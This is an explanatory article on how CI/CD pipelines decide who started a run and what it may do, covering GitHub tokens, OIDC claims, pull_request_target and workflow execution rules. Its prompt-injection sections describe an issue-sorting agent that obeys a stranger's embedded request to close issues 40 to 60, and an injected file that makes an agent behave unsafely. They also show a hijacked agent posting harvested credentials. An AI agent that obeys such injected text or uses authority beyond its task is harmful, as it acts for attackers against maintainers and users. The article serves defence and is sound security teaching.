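# Permissions and provenance for changes made by automated agents in software pipelines

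## How an automated pipeline comes to act, and on whose authority

Most software projects automate their routine work. When a programmer changes the code, a server fetches the new version, compiles it and runs the tests. When the project is ready to publish, another job uploads the finished package to the site users install it from. Programmers call this a pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). It runs without anyone watching, and some of its jobs hold credentials that can alter the code or push a new version to every user. So a project needs to control what can start a job and what the job may do. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action, make both harder to control because they now start jobs and work inside them.

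### From proposed change to published package

For example, a small public software library might provide code for reading dates that other programs install and use. Its files are stored in a repository on the hosting platform GitHub. The repository keeps every past version of the files, and each recorded change is called a commit. Anyone can read the repository, but only the library's maintainers can write to it.

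A user finds that the library misreads 29 February. She cannot write to the repository, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy, and commits a fix there. She then opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge her commit into the original. Her proposal is a forked contribution, which is a change from a fork, usually made by someone who cannot write to the original.

Opening the pull request is also an event, which is something that starts a workflow. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists which jobs to run and on which events. Other events on GitHub include new issues, pushed commits, schedules and manual starts. The library's test workflow has one job, which fetches the proposed code and runs the tests on it. A runner, which is a machine supplied by either GitHub or the project, carries out the job's steps. In GitHub's standard setup, each job gets a fresh virtual machine,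 and the steps within a job share the machine's files.

Each job needs some permission of its own, if only to read the code, so the platform creates a job token when the job starts. This token is a short-lived credential for reading or changing the repository. According to GitHub, it is unique to the job, works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and expires when the job finishes. The token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository when the project switches automation on, not to the person whose action started the job. By default, the token is read-only for a pull request from a fork.

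The tests pass, and a maintainer reads the fix and merges it into the main version of the code. A week later she manually starts the release workflow, which builds the package and uploads it to a public registry, from which other programs install it. The registry does not accept the job token, so the project keeps a publishing key as a secret, a stored credential that a job may be allowed to read. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a job can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it, and a project can also require a person's approval first. GitHub redacts secrets that a job prints to its logs, but does not guarantee this, since a program can transform the value before printing it. Anyone who obtains the key can publish under the library's name without access to the repository. The key does not show how a package was built, but signed statements called attestations can record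 this.

The library has two more jobs. A nightly build compiles the newest code and runs the slower tests. An AI agent sorts new issues, the public notes in which users report bugs or ask for features. It reads each issue, adds a label such as "bug" or "question", and posts a comment if the issue repeats an older one. This split follows GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* on agents in pipelines, which advises keeping builds, tests and releases fully deterministic and giving agents work such as sorting issues, where nobody expects identical output each time.

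| Job | What starts it | Who can cause that | What the job holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A new or updated pull request | Anyone with an account | A job token that can read |
| Issue agent | A new issue, or a manual start | Anyone with an account; maintainers | A job token that can change issues |
| Nightly build | A scheduled time | Nobody in particular | A job token that can read |
| Release | A manual start | Maintainers | The publishing key |

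### Five origins

An execution intent is the request or condition that causes an automated job to run. Its origin is the person, AI agent, timer, forked contribution or app it comes from. All five occur in an ordinary week at the date library. A maintainer starts a release, and a timer starts the nightly build. The leap-year fix, submitted from a fork, triggers the tests, as does a pull request from Dependabot, an app that proposes newer versions of the outside packages a project relies on. A maintainer also gives a bug to an AI coding agent, which writes a fix and opens its own pull request.

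Platforms have begun to make similar distinctions. In its security roadmap for automated workflows, GitHub (2026) announced rules that let an organisation specify who may trigger a workflow, including individual users, roles, GitHub Apps, Dependabot and the company's AI agent, Copilot. These rules check the actor, which is the account that the platform identifies as having caused the run. The actor is often also the origin, but an account name alone does not show whether its owner typed a command or a program did so with the owner's credentials.

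An automated run can also have several origins, each triggering the next. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, someone can set Copilot to run on a schedule or whenever a user opens an issue. If the agent then opens a pull request that starts a test run, that run traces back through the pull request to a timer or to the user who opened the issue, who may be a stranger. Anyone recording a single origin for the test run has to choose one of these.

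### Who started it, whose instructions, whose authority

"Who ran this job" can mean who started the run, whose instructions it follows, or whose authority it uses. For the library's release job, the three answers are nearly the same. A maintainer starts it, the maintainers wrote the workflow, and it uses the project's own key.

In the test job, the woman with the leap-year fix started the run, and in practice she also decides what the runner executes. The maintainers' workflow contains only the command to run the tests, while the tests and the code under test come from her copy. But the job runs with the authority of the project's app. This is a good reason to limit the job's token to read access, whether or not AI is involved.

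Suppose a maintainer manually starts the issue agent on an old, unlabelled issue. The stranger who wrote the issue ended it with a sentence asking any automated assistant to close issues 40 to 60 as duplicates, and the agent does so. The instruction came from the stranger, who could not have closed other people's issues himself. The power to close them came from the app behind the job token. The platform's record names the maintainer, who started the run, as the actor, though she never asked for the issues to be closed.

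In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a system should check every access to every object for authority, which requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". This classic security requirement is hard to meet in an automated pipeline. In the case of the closed issues, the request has three possible sources, and checking only the maintainer's authority would let it through.

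### Least privilege

The same paper contains the principle of least privilege, the rule that security engineers cite most often when they set permissions. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They offered it and seven other principles as warning signs for designers rather than absolute laws.

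The permissions in the date library's table follow the rule. If the issue agent makes a mistake, the maintainers have to clean up some labels and comments. If they had given all four jobs one powerful credential for convenience, they could have lost the package to the same mistake.

Agents make the rule harder to apply, partly because nobody knows beforehand exactly which steps an agent will take. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) attributes much of the danger to ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network access and other powers an agent gets from its environment, whether or not its task requires them. In a small test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model now well behind the frontier, the agent used a general command line in 40% of runs, although the task required only reading and writing files. Goel also describes pipelines as amplifiers of privilege. An agent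 in a tightly restricted container may still have permission to start a workflow, and that workflow may hold production credentials, so looking only at the agent's own permissions understates what it can do.

The closed issues illustrate a further limit of least privilege. The agent needs permission to label issues, and the GitHub permission that allows this also allows closing them. The agent stayed within its permissions when it closed the issues, but it was acting for the wrong person.

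### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's authority leads the program to use it for them. The name dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler held the licence and allowed the write, destroying the billing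 information.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, and the compiler had that right only for a different purpose. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. The obvious patches fail, too. A compiler that refused every file outside the customer's own directory would block legitimate uses, and so would one that refused everything in SYSX, since some customers might have proper access to files there. Checking for the billing file by name would not protect other sensitive files. Even if the staff had limited the licence to the statistics file, a customer could still have named that file for the debugging output and ruined the statistics.

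Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It carried authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and grant access to it. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and can't give it one for the billing file without having one.

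### Why an agent that reads strangers' text is exposed

The issue agent's position is close to the compiler's, because it holds a job token from the project and takes in text from the public. But almost any sentence might get a language model to act, whereas Hardy's customer had to find a particular input that the compiler would use as a file name.

Prompt injection is text that an AI agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The term comes from Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discusses examples by Riley Goodside. In the first example, Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text was an order to ignore the directions above and output "Haha pwned!!", and the model did. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injection, where the hostile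 text is in the prompt, from indirect injection, where the agent encounters it while working. Software projects offer many opportunities for indirect injection because agents routinely read issue descriptions, code comments, documentation and package descriptions. An attacker needs no access to the project beyond the ability to write something the agent will read.

Hardy's remedy only partly works for language models. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, so they could give each the right authority. A language model has no separate code for the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue. It receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National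 Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. He accepts that developers can make the attack harder, for instance by marking outside text as data or by training models to give it less weight, but he doubts that anyone will remove the risk entirely. Code repositories add a further difficulty, according to Jha and colleagues, because honest documentation is full of instructions, such as the commands for installing a package, so a filter cannot treat every instruction as an attack.

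The attack's success rate is less certain. In Goel's test, the agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs when a repository file contained injected instructions and no defence was in place. That figure comes from ten runs of one older model in a deliberately minimal set-up, so it is evidence that the problem is real but a poor guide to the rate for current systems.

The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything inside a GitHub job shares one trust domain by default. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can therefore use a command line to search configuration files, keys and logs for credentials, then post what it finds in a public comment. A chain of events that began with an issue-sorting agent led to an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026.

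David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule would have saved issues 40 to 60. Taken literally, though, it would also stop the date library's agent from doing its job, because a stranger who opens an issue has no right to label it. The maintainers want the agent to read what strangers write and then do something that strangers may not do. They can and should keep the publishing key away from the agent, but the agent, or whatever acts on its output, still needs some authority that strangers lack.

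## How a pipeline establishes what started a run

Before a runner starts work, GitHub records the run's event, actor and branch, along with the details of any issue or pull request behind it. A workflow can test these values in a condition on a job, and GitHub sends the job to a runner only if the condition is met. But the record has no field for the run's origin, so a project has to infer it from the other fields, some of which outsiders can write. *Available contexts*, GitHub's reference page for the fields, warns that an attacker may insert their own content into some of them.

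### Event name

GitHub sets the event name, and nobody else can alter it, but outsiders can choose which event to cause. Anyone with an account can open an issue, comment or propose a change, and GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* also lists starring (bookmarking) a repository. Pushing commits (uploading them to the repository) and starting a run manually both require write access.

The event also determines which code the job gets. A repository's branches are named lines of commits, and one of them, usually called main, is the default branch. A job started by a new issue gets the newest commit on the default branch. A job started by a pull request gets a trial merge of the proposed change, which is how a stranger's code ends up on the date library's runner.

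The event name is less useful for finding out who or what caused the event. A manual start can come from a button on the website, a command-line tool or a script that calls GitHub's API. If a script on a maintainer's computer started the release every Friday, the event name would be the same as if she had clicked the button.

### Actor

GitHub records the actor as both a username and a numeric account ID. An outsider who opens a pull request appears under their own username, and can't appear as a maintainer without that maintainer's credentials. But AWS warns that a different account can claim a username after its owner gives it up, and advises customers to check the ID.

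A pipeline can receive the correct account ID and still check it wrongly. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed a fault in four of the company's open-source repositories, which used AWS's build service with a filter for the account IDs that could start builds. GitHub reported every ID correctly, but the filter's pattern lacked the two characters that mark the start and end of a match, so, as InfoQ (2026) explained, it accepted any ID that contained a trusted one. With 12345 on the list, 9123456 would also pass. GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, which let researchers at the security company Wiz predict when a suitable one would come up and create apps to obtain it. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, the flaw allowed a complete takeover of the repositories, including a code library that powers AWS's web console.

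For a push, the actor is the account that uploaded the commits, which other people may have written. The author's name in a commit is only text that the committer's software fills in. A deploy key lets a machine access one repository without a user account. GitHub credits pushes made with the key to the administrator who verified it, so a server's automated pushes appear to be the administrator's.

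A separate field, the triggering actor, records the account that started the current attempt. It can differ from the actor when someone re-runs a job, which GitHub allows anyone with write access to do for up to 30 days.

### Branch and source repository

An outsider can give a branch in their own fork any name, so a pull request from a branch called "copilot/fix-leap-year" may have nothing to do with Copilot. Attackers can also use a branch name to inject commands into a workflow. In December 2024, attackers opened a pull request to Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, from a branch with a malicious name. A workflow inserted the name into a shell command, which let the attackers run code in the library's build (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). Four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner followed.

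The source repository of a pull request is harder to fake. GitHub records where the proposed branch is stored, and someone without write access can't put a branch in the original repository. The source repository is therefore the best single sign of a forked contribution, but it only shows where the commits are stored. If a maintainer copies a stranger's commit to a branch in the original repository to test it, the run looks like an internal one.

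Another field shows whether the branch that triggered the run has protection rules, such as a required review. That is some evidence of how hard the branch is to change, though not of who changed it.

### The author's relationship to the project

GitHub also labels the author of a comment, issue or pull request by their relationship to the project. OWNER is the repository's owner, MEMBER is someone in the organisation that owns it, and COLLABORATOR is someone invited to work on it. CONTRIBUTOR means only that the author has committed to the repository before. FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR is for newcomers, and NONE is for people with no association.

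An outsider can't set these labels directly, but can become a CONTRIBUTOR by getting a single spelling correction merged. A check that stops only first-time contributors therefore won't stop an attacker who is willing to make a harmless contribution first.

The label is most useful when the author and the actor are different people. For the closed issues, a job that looked up both would have found that the actor was a maintainer and the author was a stranger.

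### App and bot identity

Apps act under their own accounts, such as dependabot[bot]. The account identifies the software that acted but gives little information about who asked it to. The clearest example is github-actions[bot], the account that appears when a workflow uses its job token to open a pull request. Every workflow in the repository shares this account, whether a timer, a maintainer or a stranger's issue started the workflow. Pull requests opened this way used to start no tests. Since June 2026, they can start tests once someone with write access approves, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

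### The signed identity token

An outside service can't see GitHub's record of a run, and it can't rely on the job to report its branch accurately. OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity to another service, solves this with a signed token. The job requests an identity token from GitHub, which fills it with statements about the run, called claims, and signs it. The job then sends the token to the outside service, which checks the signature against GitHub's public key. If the job changes a claim, the signature becomes invalid. The identity token is separate from the job token and gives no access to the repository.

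Suppose the date library's nightly build stores its results on AWS. Its identity token would include these claims, here with invented names and numbers:

```
event_name:    schedule
actor:         ana
actor_id:      1001
ref:           refs/heads/main
workflow_ref:  datelib/dates/.github/workflows/nightly.yml@refs/heads/main
run_attempt:   1
aud:           sts.amazonaws.com
sub:           repo:datelib@2002/dates@3003:ref:refs/heads/main
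```

The first six claims, which relate to the run's origin, give the event, the actor's name and ID, the branch, the workflow file with the branch it came from, and the attempt number. GitHub (2023) added the actor's ID and the workflow file to help services verify the source of a job. For a pull request, the token also includes the source branch. Forgejo, an open-source alternative to GitHub, issues tokens with much the same claims.

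The last two lines are standard. The audience, "aud", is the service that the token is for. The subject, "sub", combines several facts into one string for the service to match. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the default subject ends with the branch, or with "pull_request" if a pull request started the run. But if the job uses an environment, which is a named deployment target such as "production", the environment's name replaces both. A service that checks only the subject of such a job cannot check the branch or the event.

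The numbers after the @ signs are permanent IDs, which were added recently. The older format had only names, so someone who took over an abandoned name could produce the same subject as the previous owner. Repositories created after July 15, 2026 use the new format by default, while most older ones keep the old format until their owners opt in.

### How a cloud service checks the claims

In AWS, the maintainers create a role that can write to their storage. The role's trust policy lists the conditions a token must meet: the right audience, the repository's ID and the main branch.

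At night, the job sends its token to AWS. AWS verifies the signature and expiry time, then compares the claims with the policy. All three match, so AWS returns temporary credentials for the role. If a test job for a pull request presented its token, AWS would refuse it because the branch claim would name the trial merge instead of main. The maintainers never have to store an AWS key as a secret. Some package registries similarly accept identity tokens for publishing.

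The check can use only the claims that AWS can test. AWS (2026) announced in February that policies could refer to claims specific to GitHub and several other providers. For GitHub, these include the actor, branch, repository and environment, but not the event name. The maintainers' policy therefore can't distinguish a run started by the nightly timer from one that a maintainer starts by hand, using the same workflow on main. For GitLab.com, AWS does accept a claim that shows how a run started, with values such as "schedule", "push" and "web". GitHub lets administrators choose which claims make up the subject, so a project that needs the event name could include it there.

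AWS can check a workflow's name, but anyone who can edit a workflow file can choose its name. For reusable workflows, which are files that other workflows call, GitHub provides a claim that lets AWS check the file's path. A project that wants AWS to accept only one approved file can move the job into a reusable workflow and have AWS check that path.

Even a perfect match identifies only the job, not the reason for its access request. Avirneni (2025), in *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD*, gives the example of two jobs with the same identity, only one of which has a recorded approval for deployment. He proposes that a job also present a signed approval with an expiry time, for instance from a release manager. This would distinguish the two jobs, but another system would have to be running whenever anyone deploys. The paper provides a design and sample code but no measurements.

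### Scheduled runs and re-runs

A timer has no account, so GitHub records a person as the actor for scheduled runs. If someone changes which branch is the default, GitHub makes them the actor for the scheduled workflows. In a public repository, GitHub also disables schedules after 60 days without activity. A user with write access can reactivate one by committing a change to its timing, and then becomes the actor for its runs.

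So the "ana" in the nightly build's token may only have renamed a branch last spring. She may no longer belong to the project, because removing a user from an organisation doesn't stop scheduled runs that carry their name. If the AWS policy also required Ana's account ID, as AWS's sample policy does for one actor, the nightly build would lose access as soon as another maintainer became the actor. For scheduled runs, the event name is the field to check.

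When a maintainer re-runs failed tests on a Dependabot pull request, the actor is still dependabot[bot], but the triggering actor is the maintainer. Until 2022, the re-run got the maintainer's privileges, so the bot's job could gain access to secrets. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced that re-runs would use the original actor's privileges instead. GitHub said the change was meant to make re-runs behave consistently, but it also stopped jobs from gaining extra privileges this way.

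Someone with write access but few other rights can re-run a job that a more privileged colleague started, and the job keeps the colleague's privileges. The risk is modest, since the re-run uses the same commit and branch. However, an outside service can't use GitHub's identity token to identify who started the re-run, because the token includes the attempt number but has no claim for the triggering actor.

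### A bot's branch with someone else's changes

Many projects let a workflow merge Dependabot's updates automatically because most only raise a version number. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, found that a workflow in Spring Security, a security framework for Java programs, merged pull requests if the actor was dependabot[bot]. The actor on a pull request is the last account to act on it. An outsider could open a pull request from a branch containing their own changes and then get the bot to update the branch. The bot would become the actor, and the workflow would merge all the changes, including the outsider's.

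Vincent demonstrated this on a copy of the repository, and the maintainers fixed the check. A similar workflow at Homebrew, a package manager, checked who had opened the pull request, and Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open one in somebody else's repository. Checking the source repository would also have exposed the attack, because the branch was in the attacker's fork. Vincent lists five fields from which a workflow might read a user's identity, and they can all hold different values. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, now warns developers against treating the actor as the author of a change.

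Even without an attacker, a branch's name doesn't reliably show whether Copilot or a person wrote the commits on it. Copilot normally works on a new branch with a name that starts with "copilot/", but GitHub invites reviewers to push their own commits there. If someone mentions Copilot in an existing pull request, GitHub also lets Copilot push to that pull request's branch, whatever its name.

### An agent using its owner's credentials

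A maintainer of the date library asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug. The agent edits the files, commits the change and pushes it with the credentials stored on the machine. GitHub accepts the credentials and records her as the actor. The event, the branch and her relationship to the project are also the same as if she had typed every line.

Agents that run on GitHub's servers are much easier to recognise. Copilot has its own account there, and GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a field that marks the actor as an AI agent and another that identifies the session. For agents in code editors, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that companies can collect the prompts, responses and tool calls. An administrator could later compare those records with a suspicious push, but a pipeline can't use them to decide whether to start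 a job, because they arrive separately from the run's record and cover only Copilot.

Recording the maintainer as responsible for the agent's changes is reasonable as long as the agent does roughly what she asked, since she chose the tool and should answer for what it does, as she would for a script. But if the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection and adds something to the fix, GitHub's record attributes to her a change that she neither wrote nor requested. Giving the agent its own credentials would distinguish its changes from hers.

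### One change from five origins

Suppose the date library relies on an outside calendar package, and a new version of that package fixes a bug. The library needs a one-line change to raise the version number. That change could come from any of the five origins, among which the AI agent appears twice because it can run in two places. In each case the change arrives as a pull request and starts the test job.

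| Origin | Event | Actor | Source branch | Cannot be told apart from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, typing | Pull request | The maintainer | Any name, original repository | An agent using her credentials |
| AI agent on her laptop | Pull request | The maintainer | Any name, original repository | The maintainer herself |
| AI agent on GitHub's servers | Pull request | Copilot | "copilot/…", original repository | The same agent started by a timer or a new issue |
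| Timer, through a scheduled job that opens the pull request | Pull request | github-actions[bot] | Any name, original repository | Any other job that opens one with its job token |
| Forked contribution | Pull request | The outsider | Any name, fork | An agent using the outsider's account |
| App | Pull request | dependabot[bot] | "dependabot/…", original repository | An update the bot made because someone asked |

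The event name is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish the runs. The source repository identifies the fork, and the actor separates the three automated accounts from the people. No row shows the timer, but the scheduled job that opened the pull request has its own record with "schedule" as the event. A project could trace the pull request back to the timer if it kept the link between the two runs.

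Nothing comparable exists for the first two rows, because the agent's work on the laptop happened before GitHub was involved. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, which allow or block runs based on the event and the actor, can't distinguish these rows either. Maintainers can give Copilot fewer permissions than they give themselves, but this restricts only agents that have their own account. The agent on the laptop can do whatever the maintainer's credentials allow.

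## Permissions assigned by event and actor

GitHub uses the event, and in a few cases the actor, to decide what a job's token may do and which secrets the job can read. By default, a stranger's pull request gets very little access, while a maintainer's push gets almost full access. A project can reduce these permissions in its workflow files. Since June 2026, it can also set rules outside those files on which runs may start.

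### What a job token can hold

GitHub divides a job token's permissions into areas such as code, issues, pull requests and packages. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, list 16 areas, and in most of them a job can have read access, write access or none. The date library's issue agent needs to change issues and nothing else, so its workflow file contains these lines:

```
permissions:
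  issues: write
```

Once a file declares any permission, any permission it omits defaults to none. These two lines therefore also prevent the agent's token from changing the code.

If the workflow file declares no permissions, the job gets the repository's default, which GitHub lets administrators set to permissive or restricted. The default originally let every job token write to almost everything. According to Houwing, it became read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, and older ones had to opt in. Two projects with identical workflow files can therefore give their jobs very different permissions because one project is older. If the date library dates from 2019 and nobody has changed the setting, its nightly build can rewrite the code unless the workflow file restricts its permissions.

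### Defaults for each origin

| Origin and event | Job token | Secrets the job can read |
|---|---|---|
| Member pushes a commit | Repository default, or what the file declares | Any the file names |
| Outsider's pull request from a fork | Read-only, even if the file asks for more | None |
| The same pull request, through pull_request_target | Read and write, unless the file declares less | Any the file names |
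| Dependabot's pull request | Read-only, unless the file declares more | Only those stored separately for Dependabot |
| Timer | Repository default, or what the file declares | Any the file names |
| Manual start | Repository default, or what the file declares | Any the file names |
| Another app, from a branch in the repository | Repository default, or what the file declares | Any the file names |
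| Copilot's pull request | As for a member, once someone approves the run | As for a member, once someone approves the run |
| Anyone's new issue or comment | Repository default, or what the file declares | Any the file names |

Most rows in the table are the same. GitHub reduces a job's authority mainly when the commits come from outside the repository, and otherwise assumes that someone with write access has vouched for the code. This assumption works well for scheduled runs, which always use the newest commit on the default branch. It works less well for manual runs, because the person starting one can pick any branch, including one where they have just edited the workflow file to reference another secret.

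Dependabot is an exception because its updates bring in outside code that no maintainer has read, and the tests then run that code. Other update bots create the same risk, but a bot that works from a branch in the repository, such as Renovate, gets the same permissions as a member, so the project has to reduce those permissions itself.

Copilot's session and the workflow runs its commits trigger have separate limits. During the session, Copilot can push only to the branch it is working on and read only the secrets administrators have set aside for it. After it proposes a change, the test workflow by default does not start until someone with write access approves the run. The approved job has the same authority as any other job on an internal branch, so the approver should first check whether Copilot has changed a workflow file or build script.

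The last row applies to the issue agent. The workflow file and the code belong to the maintainers, so the event is usually safe for a script that only adds labels. An AI agent, however, may follow instructions in the issue, and GitHub's defaults are the same regardless of who wrote those instructions.

### GitLab's protected branches and variables

GitLab's job token carries the permissions of the user who started the pipeline, within a limited set of operations, whereas GitHub's token belongs to an app. A GitLab user with few permissions therefore can't gain more by starting a job. But a scheduled pipeline runs with the permissions of the schedule's owner, and an agent that a maintainer starts on a stranger's issue runs with the maintainer's permissions.

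GitLab stores credentials in variables. Maintainers can mark a branch as protected, which limits who may push or merge to it. They can also mark a variable as protected, which makes it available only to pipelines on protected branches and tags. If the date library were on GitLab, its publishing key would be a protected variable, so a member who could push only to unprotected branches couldn't get the key by editing the pipeline file there. An ordinary GitHub secret isn't restricted by branch.

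The pipeline for a GitLab merge request (the equivalent of a pull request) from a fork normally runs in the fork, with the fork's variables. A member of the original project can choose to run it in that project instead, which lets the fork's code read any project variable that isn't protected.

### Two events for one pull request

When the woman with the leap-year fix opens her pull request, she triggers two events, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. A workflow can listen for either, and the choice determines how much authority the job gets.

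Under the `pull_request` event, GitHub takes everything, including the workflow file, from the trial merge of an outside contributor's commit. The contributor could therefore rewrite that file to print every secret in the project. GitHub prevents this by limiting the token to read access and withholding the secrets, whatever the file requests.

The cap also kept workflows from doing routine chores, such as labeling an outsider's pull request or commenting on it, which is why GitHub added pull_request_target in 2020, according to Houwing. Under this event, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch, and the job fetches its code from there too unless the file specifies another commit. The job receives only information about the contributor's change, such as its title and a list of changed files. Because none of the contributor's code runs, the job can have a write token and the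 project's secrets.

Both designs are reasonable. The danger arises when a maintainer who wants the tests to use a secret switches the test workflow to `pull_request_target` and adds a line to fetch the contributor's commit. Running the tests then executes the contributor's code, which can read the token and any secret the job holds. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson (2026), who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, write in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that the maintainers caught out by such triggers "weren't careless", because the unsafe file differs from the safe one by a single line.

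A stranger can compromise a workflow with text alone, without submitting code from a fork. In April 2026, an attacker commented on a pull request to elementary-data, a Python package. As Fiedler and Larson describe, a workflow that ran on new comments inserted the text into a shell script, and its job token had write access. The attacker used the injected commands to add a malicious file to the code and tag a new release. The tag triggered the project's release workflow, which uploaded the malicious version to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

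### GitHub's restrictions on pull_request_target

GitHub has restricted `pull_request_target` three times in about a year. The first change, described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), took effect on December 8, 2025. The workflow file now always comes from the default branch. Previously, it came from the pull request's target branch, so an outsider could target an old release branch and run a faulty workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on main.

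Old branches often keep such faults. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, audited release branches in June 2026 with zizmor, a program that scans workflow files for security flaws. Where maintainers had fixed a workflow's dangerous trigger on the default branch, 33% of the release branches containing that workflow still had the flaw. The December change makes the remaining pull_request_target flaws harmless without anyone editing the workflows.

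In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of actions/checkout, the ready-made step that fetches code for a job. It blocks the common forms of the pwn request, and GitHub later added the protection to older versions. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* explains that workflows naming only a supported major version, such as v4, received the protection automatically. Those that name an exact commit need a manual update. Security guides recommend naming an exact commit because the code behind a version number can be swapped, so some of the more careful projects did not get the protection automatically.

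The refusal covers only that step. According to The Hacker News (2026), a workflow can still fetch the fork's code with Git commands or fetch code from an unrelated third-party repository.

The third measure blocks the event itself. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would stop running workflows triggered by it unless a policy explicitly allowed them. Private and internal repositories are exempt, as is Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. GitHub postponed the start from November 2 to December 2 and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on November 9 and 16 so that maintainers could see what would fail. Whether permanent enforcement began on December 2 is unconfirmed. A maintainer can check by looking at recent runs, because each blocked attempt during the trials was to appear as a failed run with an error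 message.

The block prevents a mistake that many projects had made, but it doesn't apply to other events. Comments triggered the workflow that compromised elementary-data, and new issues trigger the date library's issue agent.

### Rules on who and what may start a run

The default block uses a wider system called workflow execution protections. GitHub released it as a public preview in June 2026 and made it generally available on September 17.

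Whether a workflow ran used to depend on the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so anyone who could push a branch could edit the file and decide what would run. Administrators now keep an allow list outside the workflow files, and GitHub checks it before starting a run. Actor rules list who may start workflows, and event rules list which events may trigger them. Administrators can apply these rules to a repository, an organisation or an enterprise.

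By default, write access includes the right to start workflows. An actor rule restricts that right to the accounts on a list. Suppose the date library gives a translator write access so that he can update its documentation. If he is not on the list, he can still push commits, but his pushes start no jobs. If someone steals his password and pushes a branch with a malicious workflow, that workflow will not run either.

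Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that the general release added rules for individual workflow files. The date library can now reserve its release workflow for named maintainers and leave the tests open to everyone. But a rule that covers only the release file wouldn't stop a member who isn't on the list from copying its contents into a new file and running that. The maintainers also have to cover new files or protect the publishing key directly.

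Evaluate mode lets administrators test a rule before enforcing it. GitHub records which runs the rule would have blocked but lets them go ahead. This is useful because an actor rule might block the nightly build after the person GitHub lists as its actor leaves. According to Smith, GitHub's documentation lists evaluate mode as an Enterprise Cloud feature, so a volunteer project may have to enforce a rule to find out which runs it blocks.

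The Python Software Foundation's experience suggests that converting old workflows takes more effort than setting the policy. Fiedler and Larson report that an organisation on a paid plan can turn off dangerous events for all its repositories with one policy, while one on the free plan must do it one repository at a time. In November 2026 the policy was in place for the organisation that maintains PyPI, but in the one that maintains the Python language, Larson was still converting a few repositories that relied on those events.

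### Secrets bound to a branch or workflow

The established way to tie a secret to a branch on GitHub is to store the secret in an environment, which is GitHub's term for a deployment target. The date library's maintainers can create an environment called "release", put the publishing key in it, and allow only the main branch to use that environment. A job has to name the environment to get the key.

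GitHub used to check a pull request's source branch, whose name an outsider can choose, against the environment's branch limit. Since the December 2025 change, it checks the reference that the job runs on. If the limit allows only main, a member's edited workflow on a branch called "test" fails the check, and so does an ordinary pull request, because it runs on a trial merge. A pull_request_target job passes because it runs on main. The branch limit therefore gives no protection if the maintainers write a pull_request_target workflow that names the environment and fetches a stranger's code.

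GitHub plans a more direct method called scoped secrets. A project could bind a secret to a branch, an environment or a workflow file, and a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive it. The plan would also make managing secrets a separate permission, no longer included in write access. GitHub published the plan in March 2026 and aimed for general availability in about six months. The execution protections came out on that schedule, but a release of scoped secrets is unconfirmed, so projects should still rely on environments.

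### Approval before a run starts

A project can also require a person to review a change before any job runs on it. GitHub has required approval for first-time contributors' workflows since 2021, and administrators can extend this to all outside contributors. For an ordinary pull request from a fork, the approval mostly protects the runner from misuse such as cryptocurrency mining, because the job has no access to secrets.

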